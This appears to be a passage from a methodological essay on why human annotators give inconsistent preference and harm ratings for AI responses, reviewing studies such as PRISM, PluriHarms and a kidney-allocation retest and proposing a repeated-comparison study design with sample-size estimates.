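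Each of the other three pairs contains one request worded in two ways, so these pairs give a fairer estimate. For them, 29 per cent of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 17 per cent by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But the average scores for these two prompts also differed, at 80 and 65. Random errors would largely cancel out over some 90 people, so the wording must have changed how harmful the request seemed. The three accounts of inconsistency don't cover this effect, because they all concern answers to the same question.

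### Answers with no preference behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some survey questions about politics were only weakly related to their earlier answers. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for them in PRISM by narrowing the 136 cases to 44 in which the prompt, the response and the AI model were the same. They sorted these into four categories, which only partly match the three accounts.

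| Category | Cases | Example | Nearest account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | None |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Random preference |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | Trembling hand |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A response agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | Random preference or Fechnerian |

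People form constructed preferences on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. Someone might see the answer about Kanye West as balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. This explanation is close to the random-preference account, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such answers can be reasonable. The measurement artefacts look like slips by people who didn't read the response.

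The scheme has no category for honest misjudgement. One person scored the same correct explanation of whether you can bury a geocache 89 on one occasion and 15 on another. The researchers classed this as a non-attitude because they saw no plausible reason for the difference. But the person may have doubted the facts on one occasion, which would be a Fechnerian error about value.

The 44 cases are also weak evidence about how common each category is. The researchers selected them because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so they provide no evidence about people who scored repeats consistently. The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes because they reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so that result follows from the method. They acknowledge that others might have classified the cases differently.

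Even the person who gave a greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 may have had a preference. They may have thought the reply was fine each time but had no fixed idea of which number means "fine". Suppose someone gives a polite reply 50 and a rude one 20 on Monday, then 100 and 60 on Friday. Both scores change by at least 40 points, but the polite reply scores higher on both days. Asking people to compare replies removes this kind of inconsistency, so results from ratings probably overstate the problem for reward models trained on comparisons.

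Some annotators will still have no preference between two responses. If they choose by coin toss and the rest follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the choice probabilities are the same as for slips on top of misjudgements, except that the share of annotators with no preference replaces the tremble rate. But slips are equally likely for every pair, while annotators presumably lack a preference mostly on pairs they don't care about. A correction that uses one rate for all pairs will then be wrong for most of them. Suppose half of annotators have no preference between two greetings, but everyone has a preference between two medical answers. If the greetings split 60/40 and the medical answers 80/20, the true gaps among people with a preference are 0.85 and 1.39. A correction at the average rate, 0.25, gives 0.55 and 2.20.

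It is unclear whether a developer should make this correction. If half of users don't care which greeting they get, a small gap fairly reflects how much the choice matters.

### Are inconsistent people more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flips the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They also find that the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. They conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency instead of just adding noise.

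This part of the paper measures inconsistency without repeated or reworded prompts. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each person and theme, they divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. A low ratio means the person's ratings on that theme count as consistent.

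The ratio can label careful people as inconsistent. Suppose there are two themes, child safety and finance, each with three mild prompts and three severe ones. One person rates every child-safety prompt 90 and every finance prompt 20. Another rates the mild prompts 20 and the severe ones 90 in both themes. The first person's ratio is zero and the second person's is about 1, the same as for ratings with no structure. Neither person has contradicted themselves, and the second has arguably paid more attention to what the prompts ask for. PluriHarms includes prompts with many levels of severity by design, so this problem is likely to matter in practice.

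Differences in how people treat mild prompts could also explain the difference in leniency. People who rate everything about a serious theme as harmful will have high average ratings and little variation within the theme. People who make exceptions for mild prompts will have lower averages and more variation. The lower ratings may therefore come from carelessness or from distinguishing between prompts, and the data don't show which group is right.

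The 18.6 per cent figure seems to add two separate counts together. The researchers repeatedly drew groups of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the group rated it above 50. When they drew only from the consistent half of the annotators instead of from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3 per cent. When they drew only from the inconsistent half, it changed for 11. The two counts add up to 28, which is 18.7 per cent of the prompts.

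Some verdicts would also change if the researchers removed a random half of the annotators. If 52 out of 100 people consider a prompt harmful, they will be a minority in a random half of the group about 27 per cent of the time. Such close splits are common in this dataset, because Li and colleagues aimed for 64 per cent of the prompts to come from the middle three of eleven harm levels. Without a comparison with random halves, we can't tell how many of the flips are related to inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

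### Larger and smaller retests

The largest recent retest, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), concerns kidney transplants rather than AI responses. People chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Six of the 60 comparisons in each session were repeats, and people saw each of these twice per session with the patients' sides and the order of the details shuffled.

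On average, between 6 and 20 per cent of a person's answers to a repeated question differed from that person's more common choice. These figures understate the reversal rate, which is the share of pairs of answers that disagree. If someone gives one odd answer out of six, 17 per cent of their answers differ from their usual choice, but 5 of the 15 possible pairs, or 33 per cent, disagree. The reported range corresponds to reversal rates of roughly 7 to 12 per cent at the low end and 22 to 37 per cent at the high end, depending on how unevenly the inconsistency is spread across people.

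People were less consistent on choices that were harder for them, as measured by a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their answers to other questions. As with gambles, a constant tremble rate cannot explain this. The study included attention checks in which one patient would gain nothing from a transplant and was certain to reject the kidney. Of the 1,410 participants, 183 failed at least one check. Everyone faced at least two, so if slips were spread evenly, people chose the wrong patient in at most 7 per cent of checks. Slips at that rate would reverse no more than 12.5 per cent of repeated choices, well below the reversal rate for the hardest questions, and the researchers had already excluded the people who failed.

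Some annotation projects now repeat a few questions as a quality check. Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026), in *RobotEQ 3.0*, asked ten people to choose what a robot should do in 1,800 scenarios and showed each person 20 of them twice without saying so. The benchmark's overall score then gave more weight to people who repeated their choices more often. This treats every change as an error, which would be wrong for anyone whose preferences vary. Twenty repeats are also too few to rank people by consistency. If all ten had an 80 per cent chance of repeating any given choice, the most and least consistent would still differ by more than 25 percentage points on average, by chance alone.

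*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a study in which eight annotators judged how similar two responses were, with repeated pairs and catch questions mixed in. Because the annotators didn't judge which response was better, the study is more useful as an example of study design than as evidence about preferences.

Any retest should treat ties separately. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research proposals gave the same verdict 44 per cent of the time and preferred opposite proposals only 10 per cent of the time. In the remaining 46 per cent of cases, one preferred a proposal and the other called it a tie. If one person's answers vary in the same way over time, many apparent reversals will be moves between a weak preference and a tie.

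### A study that could separate the accounts

None of these studies combines repeats with the other tests that help to tell the accounts apart. A developer could do so with about 150 annotators, who each complete two sessions a week apart. Each session has 28 comparisons:

- Eighteen come from six prompts with three responses each, A, B and C. The annotator compares all three pairs for every prompt and sees the same 18 pairs again in the second session.
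- Five pair a good answer with a copy that contains one serious mistake, such as a wrong dose. The screen highlights the words that differ.
- Five pair a good answer with a flawed copy whose paragraphs are in a different order, without any highlighting.

Each session uses new mistakes, and a short fact sheet beside every flawed copy gives the correct figure. Annotators can choose one of the two responses, "equally good", or "I can't judge". The software records who answered, which response was on the left, when the annotator finished reading, and when they chose.

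The developer should pick the three responses so that A is somewhat better than B, and B somewhat better than C. A and C are then a clear pair, and the other two pairs are close. AI ratings can help with this choice, because *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that human raters agreed with one another more when AI ratings clearly separated two responses.

The study uses two kinds of flawed copy because annotators can choose them for different reasons. A highlighted copy is so similar to the original that errors in judging the two answers nearly cancel, as with the two bicycles, so annotators who choose it have probably slipped. Changing the order of the paragraphs makes the comparison harder again, so annotators can choose that copy through either a slip or a misjudgement. Changes of mood should not lead anyone to choose either kind, provided the mistakes are too serious for any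 reader to overlook for the sake of a nicer layout.

The next table gives the expected counts if each account were the whole explanation. All the accounts are set to produce an 80/20 split on close pairs, the split implied by the 75 repeated comparisons, so that their predictions are comparable. The Fechnerian predictions use logistic errors and assume that the gap for a clear pair, or for a reordered copy, is twice the gap for a close pair.

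| | Total | Trembling hand | Fechnerian | Random preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals, close pairs | 1,800 | 576 | 576 | 576 |
| Reversals, clear pairs | 900 | 288 | 100 | 0 to 432 |
| A chosen over C, first session | 900 | 720 | 847 | 540 to 900 |
| Flawed copy chosen, highlighted | 1,500 | 300 | 0 to 88 | 0 |
| Flawed copy chosen, reordered | 1,500 | 300 | 88 | 0 |

A tie button would show when annotators answer without having a preference. Suppose they have no preference in 64 per cent of close pairs, or 1,152 pairs, and a firm one in the rest. If they had to choose, they would pick at random in those 1,152 pairs and produce 576 reversals, the same number as under the other accounts. With a tie button, they would answer "equally good" both times in those pairs and never reverse a choice.

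A mixture is more likely than any of these pure cases. If preferences vary and annotators also answer at random 4 per cent of the time, they will choose about 30 of the 1,500 highlighted copies and about 30 of the reordered ones, and close pairs will still produce hundreds of reversals.

### How many annotators it takes

The hardest difference to detect is the one between the two kinds of flawed copy, because both error rates are low. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference between error rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs about

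n = (1.96 + 1.28)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers of each kind. If slips alone produce errors 3 per cent of the time and misjudgements raise this to 6 per cent for reordered copies, n is about 1,000.

That calculation treats all the answers as independent, but some annotators are more careful than others, so answers from the same person are correlated. If that correlation is 0.05, collecting ten answers per person increases the required number by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. The study then needs about 1,450 answers of each kind, or 145 people. This slightly overestimates the number needed, because the same people judge both kinds of copy, which makes the comparison more precise.

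With 150 people, the margin of error for the reversal rate on close pairs would be about 3 percentage points, compared with at least 10 for the 75 repeated comparisons. The margin for each person would still be far too large to judge individuals. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator to estimate individual consistency reliably, but with 18 repeats and a true agreement rate of 68 per cent, the margin is more than 20 points either way.

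The study would collect 8,400 comparisons, which would cost $4,200 at 50 cents each, the price Ghafouri and colleagues use in their example. The developer would have to recruit more than 150 people, because many won't return for later sessions. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in the kidney study, only 404 completed three or more sessions. The developer should also compare the first-session error rates of people who return and people who don't, since those who drop out may be more careless.

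### In what order to analyse the answers

Later estimates depend on earlier ones, so the developer should fix the order before collecting data.

1. Separate reversals from moves to or from a tie. Someone who changes from "equally good" to A has not contradicted themselves as much as someone who changes from B to A.
2. Estimate slips from the highlighted copies. If annotators choose the flawed copy 3 per cent of the time, slips explain a reversal rate of 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 5.8 per cent, and the rest of the reversals need another explanation.
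3. Compare the reordered copies with the highlighted ones. A higher error rate shows that annotators misjudge value when the comparison is hard.
4. Compare reversal rates for close and clear pairs, and use the annotators' identities to separate each person's changes from lasting disagreement between people.
5. Check the triples with a model that lets annotators differ, because pooled data can break the Bradley-Terry formula even when every annotator follows it.
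6. Use response times last, and compare them only within one person's answers to similar pairs. They depend on more assumptions than anything else in the study.

The results will set an upper limit on how many reversals could be due to slips, but they will measure misjudgements less precisely. An annotator who chooses 6 per cent of the reordered copies may misjudge close pairs far more often, because the difference in value is smaller. Inserting mistakes of varying seriousness would help to estimate how much more often. The remaining reversals may come from varying preferences or from misjudgements that inserted mistakes don't reveal, such as overrating a confident tone. Asking annotators which of their conflicting choices they stand by can supplement the counts but not replace them, because their explanations may be rationalisations.

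### Memory, fatigue, position and learning

A week between sessions makes annotators less likely to remember their first answers and repeat them, and the developer can ask afterwards which pairs they recognised. Repeating a few pairs within the same session would also be informative, but the results would be hard to interpret. If people reverse their choices more often after a week than after half an hour, they may have forgotten their first answers, or their mood may have lasted through the first session and changed by the second session.

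The position of responses on the screen can inflate or hide reversals. Suppose 10 per cent of annotators always click on the left and the others reverse 32 per cent of their answers. If every response stays on the same side in the repeat session, the overall reversal rate is 29 per cent. If the responses swap sides, the left-clickers reverse every time and the rate rises to 39 per cent. The developer should swap sides for a random half of the repeats. The difference between the two rates, 10 percentage points here, estimates the share of answers that depend only on position. Developers should check AI judges in the same way. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, GPT-5.2 picked the same response in both orders for only 77.7 per cent of pairs.

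Tired annotators make more slips and may consider fewer aspects of each answer. Annotators who are learning what they want may also consider fewer aspects, because they have worked out which ones matter to them. Keswani and colleagues saw the more consistent participants rely increasingly on the single most important detail about each patient, and could not tell from the choices whether fatigue or learning was responsible. The highlighted copies can partly distinguish the two, because fatigue should make people choose them more often as a session goes on, while learning should not. This works only if the software shuffles the question order for each person.

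Learning can also produce lasting changes of mind. If each annotator's choice probabilities stay the same between sessions, switches towards the response with the higher AI rating should be as common as switches away from it. Among 576 independent reversals, we would expect 288 in each direction. A split more uneven than about 312 to 264 would suggest that preferences or habits had shifted. Averaging the two answers would then be a poor summary, and the developer would have to decide which session better represents what people want.

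Ten of the 28 comparisons in each session contain an inserted mistake, far more than in ordinary annotation work. Annotators who notice this may start looking for factual errors and pay less attention to tone or length. A second group of annotators who see the same triples without any flawed copies would show whether the inserted mistakes change how people choose between ordinary responses.
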